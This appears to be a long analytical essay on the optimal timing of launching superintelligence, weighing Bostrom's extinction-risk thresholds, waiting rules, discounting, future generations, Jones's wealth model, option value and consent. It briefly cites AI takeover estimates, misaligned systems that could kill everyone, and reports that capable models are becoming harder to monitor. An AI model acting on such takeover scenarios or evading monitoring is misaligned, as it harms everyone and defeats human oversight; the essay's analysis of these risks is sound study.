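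The 97 percent figure is easy to misread. Just below the threshold, launching gives people an average of slightly more than 40 years, but this average combines a 97 percent chance that everyone dies immediately with a 3 percent chance of lives lasting many centuries. Few people would give up 40 ordinary years for that gamble. The calculation also compares launching only with never launching, although a developer could launch later at a lower risk. When a commenter treated the threshold as an acceptable level of risk, Bostrom replied that this description would "risk being highly misleading". His own table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which probably added to the confusion. The Brazilian magazine Exame wrote in *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (May 2026) that, by the study's logic, building an AI that destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100 would still be mathematically justifiable.

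Bostrom's *p* covers only extinction. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97 percent. The commenter cousin_it objected that survival could be worse than death, for example if a small group used the AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failed launch left people alive for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as ordinary life is good, the threshold would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. That assumption is extreme, but it is fairly hopeful to assume that every failure would mean a quick death.

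### When another year of waiting pays

For a developer that has a working system, the more useful question is whether to launch now or next year. Let *m* be the share of people who die in a year, and suppose that a year of safety work lowers *p* by an amount *d*. If the developer launches now, each living person has a 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. If it waits, only a share 1 − *m* of those people are still alive at the launch, but their chance has risen to 1 − *p* + *d*. The ordinary year they live through in the meantime is tiny compared with 1,400, so a simple version of the calculation can ignore it. Waiting is then better when

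(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*

Multiplying this out and dropping the very small term *m* × *d* leaves

*d* > *m*(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the loss from waiting. A person who dies during the year misses only a chance at a successful launch, so the loss is smaller when *p* is high.

If 1 percent of people die each year and the risk *p* is 20 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. A developer that could lower the risk from 20 to 19 percent in a year should wait, while one that could only get it to 19.5 percent should launch.

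Bostrom uses a much higher death rate of 2.5 percent a year, because a constant rate at that level gives people an average of 40 remaining years. If *p* starts at 20 percent, a one-year wait must then lower it by about 1.9 points to be justified, after a small allowance for the year itself. But most deaths come in old age. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. The rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, but for a wait of less than a decade, 1 percent is much closer to the truth than 2.5 percent.

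The difference in death rates can greatly change the answer. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of whatever remains each year. With Bostrom's death rate, the best wait is about eight months. With a rate of 1 percent, it is about eight years, because each year's reduction in risk justifies the delay up to the eighth year, when *p* falls from 9.6 to 8.6 percent. This sensitivity is a good reason to follow Bostrom's advice not to fixate on his exact numbers.

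### What moves the best date

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. One is the speed of safety progress. Slow and fast progress both favour an early launch, and the longest waits come in between. If safety work achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for little reduction in risk. If it works very quickly, a short wait removes most of the risk. For a starting risk of 50 percent, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that it is best to launch at once if the remaining risk falls by 1 percent a year, but to wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent, 3.9 years at 50 percent and 1.7 years at 90 percent.

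A starting risk of 50 percent is plausible. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. A takeover need not mean extinction, so his estimate isn't quite the same as *p*. But a developer that put *p* that high and expected safety to improve by 10 percent a year could not use Bostrom's basic model to defend an immediate launch.

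Discounting means giving less weight to a benefit because it comes later. Bostrom adds a discount rate of 3 percent a year for impatience alone. At this rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years enjoyed now, and 40 years are worth about 18. Under his formulas, the highest risk worth accepting to launch now rather than never falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Discounting usually makes the best launch date later, because most of the benefit lies in the distant future but the risk comes at launch.

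A better quality of life after launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner, because each year of waiting is a year of the worse life. This effect has a limit because once life after launch is good enough, the chance of reaching it is what matters, and rushing can lower that chance. With the 3 percent discount rate, a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent progress a year, the best wait is 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good and 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good.

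Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects to live a very long time. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin for double their remaining life if tails meant immediate death. When he adds this caution to the model, using a value from health economics research, most of the waits become longer again.

The table shows how these changes move the best date in five cases from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column includes the changes from the columns before it.

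| Starting risk, and share of the remaining risk removed each year | Basic model | Add 3% discounting | Make life twice as good after launch | Make extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 20%, 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
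| 50%, 1% a year | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 80%, 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

The other assumptions hardly matter if safety work goes quickly. If it goes slowly, a choice about discounting can shift the best launch date by decades, and no experiment can settle that choice.

The risk remaining on the best launch date can be very high even in the last column, where the model includes some caution about gambling with one's life. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the developer launches when *p* is still about 48 percent. One reason is that Bostrom adds only mild caution. A person with this attitude would accept a coin toss between immediate death and a little more than two and a half times as much life, measured in discounted years. Some people would take that bet, but many would want much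 better odds.

Bostrom's last refinement is priority to the worse off, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. He gives no table for this, but argues that it makes the best launch date earlier. Old and sick people may die before a launch becomes safer, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

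Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, which holds that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from further years. This would make the best launch date significantly later, since the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. He rejects the view because the illness and loneliness that now come with old age would be gone after a successful launch. Even today, old people value their time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

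A weakness in Bostrom's argument about priority is that he ranks people by how badly off they would be without a launch. If the launch killed everyone, small children would have had the shortest lives, so someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off has a reason to be more careful than he suggests.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress would speed up once a working AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help with the research. He calls this a "safety windfall". In a typical scenario, the remaining risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

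If the system is ready now, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent. The pause ends when the rapid gains run out, by which time the risk has roughly halved, to about 10 or 26 percent respectively. This result depends less on the death rate than the earlier ones did. From 10 percent, another year of work would lower *p* by only about half a percentage point, but the simple waiting rule requires a drop of 0.9 points even if only 1 percent of people die each year.

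Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to a working AGI quickly and then taking care over the final step. Suppose AGI would normally be ten years away, the risk starts at 20 percent, and safety improves by 5 percent a year in the meantime. If a developer could skip the ten years, the best plan in his model would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10 percent. Taking the ten years and then pausing for less than four months would lower the risk at launch to about 8 percent, but people would get the benefits nine years later.

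The case for hurrying assumes that the windfall from studying the real system would be just as large if researchers had no time to prepare. This seems doubtful, since a team that had spent ten years developing methods would probably learn more from it. OpenAI's experience is some evidence for a windfall of some kind. It found new failures in its long-horizon model only when staff began to use it, and built better safeguards during the pause that followed. But AISI has found that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor, so the real system may be harder to study than its predecessors. Bostrom's rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AGI.

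The other half of the slogan applies directly to a developer that has finished its system but can't yet answer the foundational questions. In seven of Bostrom's eight scenarios, a developer facing a 20 percent risk should pause, usually for between a few months and sixteen months. People who cite the paper to support launching as soon as possible tend to miss this.

Bostrom also models a developer that doesn't know its starting risk and runs safety tests during the pause. In the model, it should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. The tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and the average risk at launch still ranges from about 4 to 21 percent across the scenarios. Bostrom adds that tests are only valuable if the people in charge will let the results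 change their decision.

His support for a pause depends on who carries it out and when. A pause that comes too early may look pointless, and people may then refuse a later one that would have helped. A national ban may push the work into military projects or to less careful countries. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a ban, AI may advance more suddenly when the ban ends. A pause might also never end, because whoever is in charge can always find a reason to wait a little longer.

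One commenter replied that most of these are failures to pause properly, and that a successful pause would cover chips and algorithms too. That is true, but governments have to choose among the pauses they could achieve, and Bostrom argues that some of those would be worse than no pause.

Few of these dangers apply to a leading developer that delays its own launch. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, partly because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says the leading companies are only a few months apart, so such a pause may end well before the 1.3 years that is often optimal in his model.

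### Medicine without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is weaker if people can live much longer without a launch. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated how likely medicine was to extend life on its own. Another suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

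In one scenario Bostrom tests, medical advances cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists, before any launch. For a system that is ready now and has a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause then rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If the discount rate is also halved, to 1.5 percent, it rises to 14.9 years. He says that if we became confident of a 90 percent drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI.

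He doubts that this will happen soon. New treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people, and technical progress on ageing has been slow. He thinks cryonics may already work, but hardly anyone signs up for it. He also thinks that if the death rate changes suddenly around the arrival of AGI, it is more likely to rise than fall, for example because AI makes it easier to build biological weapons.

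These doubts are reasonable, but they don't answer the complaint that the main results leave out the chance of a medical breakthrough. Even a 20 percent chance of one within a few decades should make the best launch date somewhat later. A developer with a working AGI could also raise that chance while it delays the launch. If it can use the system for safety research with monitors and limited permissions, it can probably use it for medical research in the same way. Bostrom allows for this when he mentions specialised applications that don't require full deployment.

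### What people want besides more years

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, one of Bostrom's harshest critics, calls the restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom present arguments for rushing ahead and, if anyone objects, reply that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. He has nightmares about policymakers taking the paper literally. He also faults the paper for not mentioning consent, which is a separate question from the size of the benefits.

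In the discussion on LessWrong, Bostrom defended the method by saying that he had explored the impersonal view in several earlier papers and that philosophers often examine one position at a time. This is a fair defence of the project, but a weaker one of how he wrote it up. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is so only on a person-affecting view. Bostrom does say that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but the coverage in Exame suggests that readers remember the 97 percent better than this disclaimer.

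Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this. Still, a developer that overrode such preferences because it thought people were confused about their own interests would be acting paternalistically, with everybody's lives at stake.

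Many people want their children to have happy lives and humanity to continue, as the AI researcher Jan Kulveit noted in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom's answer about children is that a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. He expects the two to roughly cancel out. This works reasonably well for people already alive, but not for descendants who don't exist yet, since they have no dying relatives for whose sake they would want an earlier launch.

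Bostrom agreed that a wish for the world not to end belongs in a different analysis. The journalist Steven Levy raised the same problem in a Wired interview with Bostrom, quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. When Bostrom said that everyone dies if nobody builds AI, Levy replied that extinction would also mean nobody is born afterwards. Bostrom said he had been very concerned about that, but that this paper was about what would be best for people living now.

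Habryka thinks people alive today care a lot about the future of humanity. He suggested asking politicians about a world in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death, and was confident that almost any of them would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future generations, and often leave them large debts. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. This evidence shows that most people put themselves and their families first, but not that they give the future no weight, as the model requires.

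Giving even a small weight to future generations makes a large difference to the best launch date. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the original model, if the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is eight months and life expectancy is about 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and still have a life expectancy of about 1,008 years. The longer wait lowers the risk of extinction at launch from roughly 19 percent to 6 percent. In all the cases the commenter tried, the launch came at least four years later than in the original model.

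This happens because expected life changes slowly around the best date. Launching several years late takes away a fairly small share of each person's very long expected life, so almost any other reason for caution can justify waiting. Bostrom's dates are therefore too early for people who care even slightly about humanity continuing. In his own model, they could wait much longer and lose only a modest amount of expected life.

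### Who gets the extra years?

The models also assume that everyone benefits from a successful launch. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. Launching would then be worthwhile under the go/no-go rule only if *p* were below about 1 in 80,000.

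Less extreme cases are more worrying, because the average can hide them. If one person in ten received the treatment, the threshold would still be 77 percent. The other nine would face up to a 77 percent chance of death for no benefit, yet the average outcome would improve. Bostrom accepts that some countries and companies might gain more than others, but leaves this outside the scope of the paper. Wide access is plausible, since the cost of such treatments might well fall quickly in a world with superintelligence. But the high thresholds depend on wide access, so a developer that relied on them would need a credible plan for sharing the benefits.

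Bostrom says in a footnote that *p* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. This led one commenter to a more troubling version of the charge, in which a launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the other 3 percent about 1,400 years each. In the go/no-go model, this is exactly as good as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the certain killing of 97 percent horrifying. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think that the gamble with everyone's lives is worse, because the surviving 3 percent could at least have descendants.

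Bostrom replied that the simple model was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He also said that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are identical, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Those are good reasons not to equate the two cases. But the distinction between killing people and allowing progress does more to justify a government's decision not to ban AI than a developer's decision to launch it, because the government would be allowing a risk that the developer creates.

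## How does the answer change with future generations, caution and irreversibility?

Bostrom calculates his launch dates on the assumptions that only people alive today count and that the developer can quantify the danger. Dropping either assumption can lead to a very different date for the same system.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered delay from the impersonal view, starting with what seems to be an argument for hurrying. Our local supercluster of galaxies has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

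Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Losing a decade of that future is trivial compared with losing all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1 percent of a billion.

Waiting a year makes sense if it lowers *p* by as little as one in a billion. For people alive today, the waiting rule required a reduction of about 0.8 percentage points when *p* was 20 percent.

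The 2003 essay also has a short section on the person-affecting view, where Bostrom says that someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. His 2026 paper therefore develops a point he had already made and doesn't retract the older argument.

The figure of 10 million years assumes that a good year in the distant future matters about as much as a good year now. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, an endless future is worth only about 33 years of the present, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about four months. The figure also assumes that a civilisation that survives the launch will last. If it faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year, it could expect to survive for about 1,000 years, and the same reduction in risk would justify waiting about ten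 years.

Some people also object that an AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own, so the future would not be empty. That civilisation would have to be almost as good as ours to change the conclusion. Even if it were 90 percent as good, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of a million years. We also have little reason to be confident that a system with goals nobody intended would create anything of value.

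### When waiting is dangerous too

If nothing else threatened humanity, the impersonal view could justify waiting thousands of years for tiny improvements in safety. But humanity could also die out in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent both.

A state risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts, while a transition risk comes once, from leaving it. A climber stuck on a crumbling ledge faces a state risk for as long as she stays there and a transition risk when she climbs down. Launching an AGI is a transition risk, and waiting prolongs the state risks that a successful launch would end.

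Let *b* be the chance that something other than the launch wipes out humanity in a given year. If the developer waits *t* years, the chance that humanity comes through both dangers is

(1 − *b*)^*t* × (1 − *p*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is the catastrophe probability after *t* years of safety work. Another year of waiting raises this chance when

*d* > *b*(1 − *p*)

where *d* is again the amount by which the year's work lowers *p*. This is the waiting rule from the person-affecting model, with the yearly chance of extinction in place of the yearly death rate. The two views therefore ask the developer to do the same calculation with a different number in it.

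Suppose safety work removes a fixed share *r* of the remaining risk each year. The developer should then launch once *p* has fallen to about

*b* / (*b* + *r*)

If *b* is 0.1 percent and *r* is 10 percent, this is about 1 percent. A launch risk that starts at 20 percent falls to that level in 29 years. Waiting until then gives humanity about a 96 percent chance of survival, compared with 80 percent for an immediate launch, even with a 3 percent risk of extinction from other causes during the wait.

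*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy a superintelligence. In that model, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should not wait for zero risk. If safety work removes only 3 percent of the remaining risk each year, they should launch once the risk falls to about 3 percent.

An actor that cares mostly about itself should accept more risk. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction in a war would put that figure in place of *b*, and with 10 percent safety progress it would launch at about 9 percent. Publishing a safety method that cuts the risk from 12 to 8 percent could therefore persuade such a government to launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was 1 percent. The method does less harm if the government would have reached 9 percent on its own within a few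 years, because then it mostly brings the launch forward.

The model's weak point is *b*, because nobody knows whether the yearly risk of extinction is nearer to one in a thousand or one in a million. Most wars and pandemics that people worry about would leave survivors. At one in a million, the threshold falls to about 0.001 percent. The model also assumes that a successful launch removes every other danger, which favors launching.

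Some of the state risk may come from AI itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. Adding a month of safety work at the start of the period lowers the total risk of catastrophe. After about month 16, an extra month raises it, because the model already in use is dangerous and little future danger remains for new research to reduce. These figures come from an illustrative scenario that assumes the danger ends when the period does. Still, they suggest that pausing at the last moment can increase the risk if the developer keeps its system running. The pause is much safer if the system is switched off or tightly restricted.

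Delay makes people safer only through the safety research they do during it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish state risk from transition risk for technology in general. State risk depends only on how advanced our technology is, so moving slowly means spending more years at each dangerous level. Transition risk comes from each step forward, and in Gan's model slower progress leaves that risk unchanged.

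### How much is more wealth worth?

AI could also make people very rich, and some of the enthusiasm for an early launch rests on that. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction the money could justify. The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which he describes with a standard utility function:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

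Here *c* is how much a person consumes in a year, and γ (gamma) sets how fast additional consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the second term becomes log *c*. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes life better than death.

Jones chooses *ū* to fit how Americans trade money against the risk of dying. They value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. If that average counts as 1 and γ is 2, the function becomes

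*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*

An average American now has a utility of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Someone choosing between today's income forever and infinite wealth should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death, about 14 percent. Jones's threshold for infinite wealth is half that, because incomes would grow by 2 percent a year even without AI.

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, without limit, so enough wealth can make up for almost any risk. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk worth taking in several of Jones's cases.

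| Value of extra wealth | Growth rises to 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (γ = 1.01, nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Falls faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 1, any risk of extinction below 100 percent is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. When γ is 2 or more, wealth alone justifies an extinction risk of at most about 7 percent.

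Longer lives raise the threshold again, as the last column shows. Extra years of life don't diminish in value the way extra dollars do, and Jones points out that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. His model discounts the future at 1 percent a year and adds a 1 percent annual chance of dying, for a total of 2 percent. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of well-being worth a third more. That gain would justify a 25 percent risk of extinction even if no one became richer.

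This is why Jones can seem much more cautious than Bostrom even though they agree on a good deal. Both find that the case for taking large risks depends on medicine. A person can also doubt that extra years keep their value. For example, someone who thinks that no life, however long, could be more than twice as good as the one she already expects should never accept a risk above 50 percent, even if the launch would let her live for 1,400 years.

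Poor people have more to gain. With γ at 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the American average has a utility of 3, and infinite wealth would more than double it. On the simple comparison above, this person should accept a risk of up to 57 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 7 percent. The 57 percent figure applies only if the wealth reaches the poor, who have the least influence over whether that happens.

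One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When he gives more weight to the future and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the threshold for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ at 2, as expected. But if AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises to 91 percent, partly because he keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population. The result is milder if the number of births each year is fixed instead. If each person then lives twice as long, the population doubles, and a utilitarian should accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

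The apparent contradiction arises because the two papers make different comparisons. Jones compares launching now with never launching, so all future generations lose the longer lives if the planner decides against launching. In *Astronomical Waste*, the good future still comes, but a little later. If a safer launch will still be possible in ten years, future generations lose almost nothing by waiting. Jones says that it may be best to delay until safety work can no longer lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply after that. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses for safety work to the model. A correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

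A developer should therefore not launch if its risk is above the threshold from Jones's model, but even if its risk is below the threshold, it may do better to wait.

### Keeping the option open

A developer that delays launching an AGI can still launch it later, but it can't undo a launch. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that the same asymmetry gives extra value to preserving wild land instead of building on it. The planner may know more later, and can only use that knowledge if the land is still there. Comparing the average benefits of building and preserving, then picking the larger, leaves out this value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two choices the planner could commit to today.

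Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its system is aligned and a 20 percent chance that it would kill everyone. The developer scores a successful launch as 100 and extinction as 0, so launching has an expected score of 80. It could also scrap the system and build another, which it scores as 70 because of the delay and the remaining risk. If it had to commit today, it would launch, since 80 is more than 70.

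Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal which kind of system it has. It would launch an aligned system and scrap a dangerous one, which gives

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94

Subtracting 1 percent for the people who die during the year leaves about 93. The option to wait is worth 13 points, more than the difference between launching and scrapping.

The tests don't have to be perfect. If an aligned system always passes and the tests catch half of the dangerous systems, waiting scores about 86, which is still better than launching. In this example, the tests need to catch only about 6 percent of dangerous systems to justify waiting a year. If they catch none, the developer has lost a year for nothing. The OECD chapter makes the general point that delay gains nothing if our ignorance cannot be resolved.

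The developer also needs a good alternative to launching if the test goes badly. If its only alternative were to give up on AGI for good, that alternative would score about 3 on the person-affecting view, since 40 years is about 3 percent of 1,400. Even a perfect test would then raise the average only from 80 to 80.6, which is not enough to make up for the year's delay. Option value is high when the developer can repair or replace a system that fails.

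Option value can also disappear when the only way to get the information is to go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that this strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the California coast, where nobody knows whether there is enough to be worth extracting until somebody drills. They think such cases are less common than people assume. Biologists can find out whether a rainforest plant has medical uses, for instance, without clearing the forest.

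AI developers often say that they learn by deploying, and they are partly right. Staff at OpenAI, for example, found failures in the long-horizon model that earlier tests had missed. But an exploratory well is small and the company can cap it, so the nearest equivalent for AI is limited use under monitoring, not a full launch. Information that only a launch can provide comes too late to inform the decision to launch. If that information is essential, option value can't justify more waiting, but the developer also can't reduce its uncertainty beforehand and must decide whether to accept the risk as it stands.

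Waiting also closes off some options. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where postponing an expensive programme allows some irreversible warming. If an AGI developer waits, people who die in the meantime can't be brought back, and a rival may launch first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the latter case. Irreversibility is a reason to count the value of learning, but it doesn't automatically make a launch wrong. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversibility alone rules out an action.

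### When nobody can defend a probability

All of these calculations require a value for *p*, and Gan collects several estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 75 percent in its example of development at full speed. The forecasters at Samotsvety gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures don't all describe the same event, but that explains only part of the spread. A developer would find it hard to justify basing a decision about everybody's survival on their average.

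One alternative is to decide without probabilities. Under the maximin rule, people choose the action whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. A launch could kill everyone, while a delay seems only to postpone some benefits, so maximin appears to favour waiting however small *p* is. Precautionary rules are usually less extreme. Under a typical one, when an action carries a credible threat of irreversible catastrophe, a lack of proof that the catastrophe will happen does not justify going ahead, and whoever wants to act must show that the action is safe enough.

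Critics reply that waiting can end in catastrophe too. For example, a pandemic that a superintelligence would have stopped might wipe out humanity. The worst outcome is then extinction whether or not the developer launches, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A rule that forbids every action that might lead to extinction would forbid both launching and waiting. People who take the person-affecting view can add that without a launch everyone now alive will die anyway, only later and not all at once.

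Maximin fails as a general rule, as does any rule based only on what is possible, because it treats a remote danger the same as a likely one.

Defenders of precaution reply by narrowing the rule. It should apply only to threats that people can describe in some detail, and should compare how much danger each choice adds. Waiting a year adds another year of risks that humanity has lived with for decades, while a launch adds a danger that nobody has faced, from a system whose goals nobody can check. The comparison isn't perfect, because survivors will always see a past without extinction, however high the risk was, as Tegmark and Bostrom noted about the colliders. It also reintroduces a rough judgment of likelihood, which the rule was meant to avoid.

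A developer can make that rough idea explicit by giving each uncertain quantity a range, then choosing the action with the best result under the worst assumptions in those ranges. For example, *p* might be between 1 and 50 percent, and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes at most 1 percent. Under the worst assumptions, launching now gives humanity a 50 percent chance of survival. Waiting ten years gives at least a 63 percent chance if safety work removes at least 5 percent of the remaining risk from launching each year. If safety work might achieve nothing, waiting guarantees only a 45 percent chance, and the cautious choice is to launch now.

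That last result is surprising, but it follows from considering the worst case for both launching and waiting. In this example, waiting is better if safety work is sure to remove slightly more than 1 percent of the remaining risk each year. That is a small reduction, and a developer with a working system to study should usually be able to achieve it. The same method does not support waiting forever, because at a risk of 1 percent a year, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving the next century.

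Gan reaches a similar conclusion about when a regulator can keep two proposed government promises, one to cap the risk of catastrophe each month and the other to limit how long safety measures can delay development. In his main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so the research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months, and the deadline allows 30. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

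### Values or facts?

Much of the disagreement about launching is about two numbers in the waiting rule. The first is the yearly loss from waiting, which depends partly on values. Someone who counts only people alive today uses their death rate, about 1 percent. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival uses the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which was 0.1 percent in the example. The second number is the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year, which is a question of fact.

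The table shows how long a developer should wait if *p* starts at 20 percent, with the risk at launch in brackets.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Counting people alive today | Counting humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once (20%) | 79 years (9%) |
| 10% | 8 years (8.6%) | 29 years (0.9%) |
| 50% | 4 years (1.3%) | 7 years (0.2%) |

The best launch dates under the two moral views differ by a lifetime if safety research is slow, but by only three years if it is fast, and in the fast case the developer should wait under either view. Two people who disagree about future generations may therefore make the same choice for the next few years if they agree about the research.

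The research won't settle other disagreements about values, such as how much a very long life is worth, how quickly wealth loses its value, and how much caution is right when nobody can defend a probability. Experts also can't soon settle the yearly risk of extinction from war or disease, or the chance that medicine will slow ageing without a superintelligence, though both are factual questions.

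The speed of safety research should be easier to study, but Gan notes that nobody has measured how quickly it reduces catastrophic risk. Amodei has argued that today's models make the research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour within days, which fits his claim. How much that lowered *p* is unknown, and a developer needs at least a rough estimate before it can say that waiting another year would cause more deaths than it prevents.

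## May a company impose this risk on everyone else?

The calculations so far add up gains and losses as if humanity were one person deciding about its own future, but a company that launches an AGI is deciding for about eight billion other people. Suppose a neighbour takes your savings without asking and places a bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling the money and a 40 percent chance of losing it all. On average you come out 20 percent ahead, but you would have a complaint against him even if he won.

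But nobody can live without putting other people at some risk. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, uses driving as an example. Most people find a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian unacceptable, but if a 1 in a billion chance were also unacceptable, nobody could drive. The article adds that standard moral theories don't easily explain the difference or show where to draw the line. A developer that wants to rely on a favourable average has the same difficulty.

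### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine a taxi ride with their two closest relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

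Häggström thinks three differences each give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The passengers know the odds, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. A rogue AI might kill eight billion people, while the crash would kill four. Altman had also asked few or none of the people he might be endangering, whereas the driver at least asks.

He is right about the odds and the permission. The size of the stakes is less clear because, as he acknowledges, the benefits are larger too. The jump is also such a bad trade that consent hardly matters. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1 percent chance of death means losing about five months of life on average, in exchange for five minutes.

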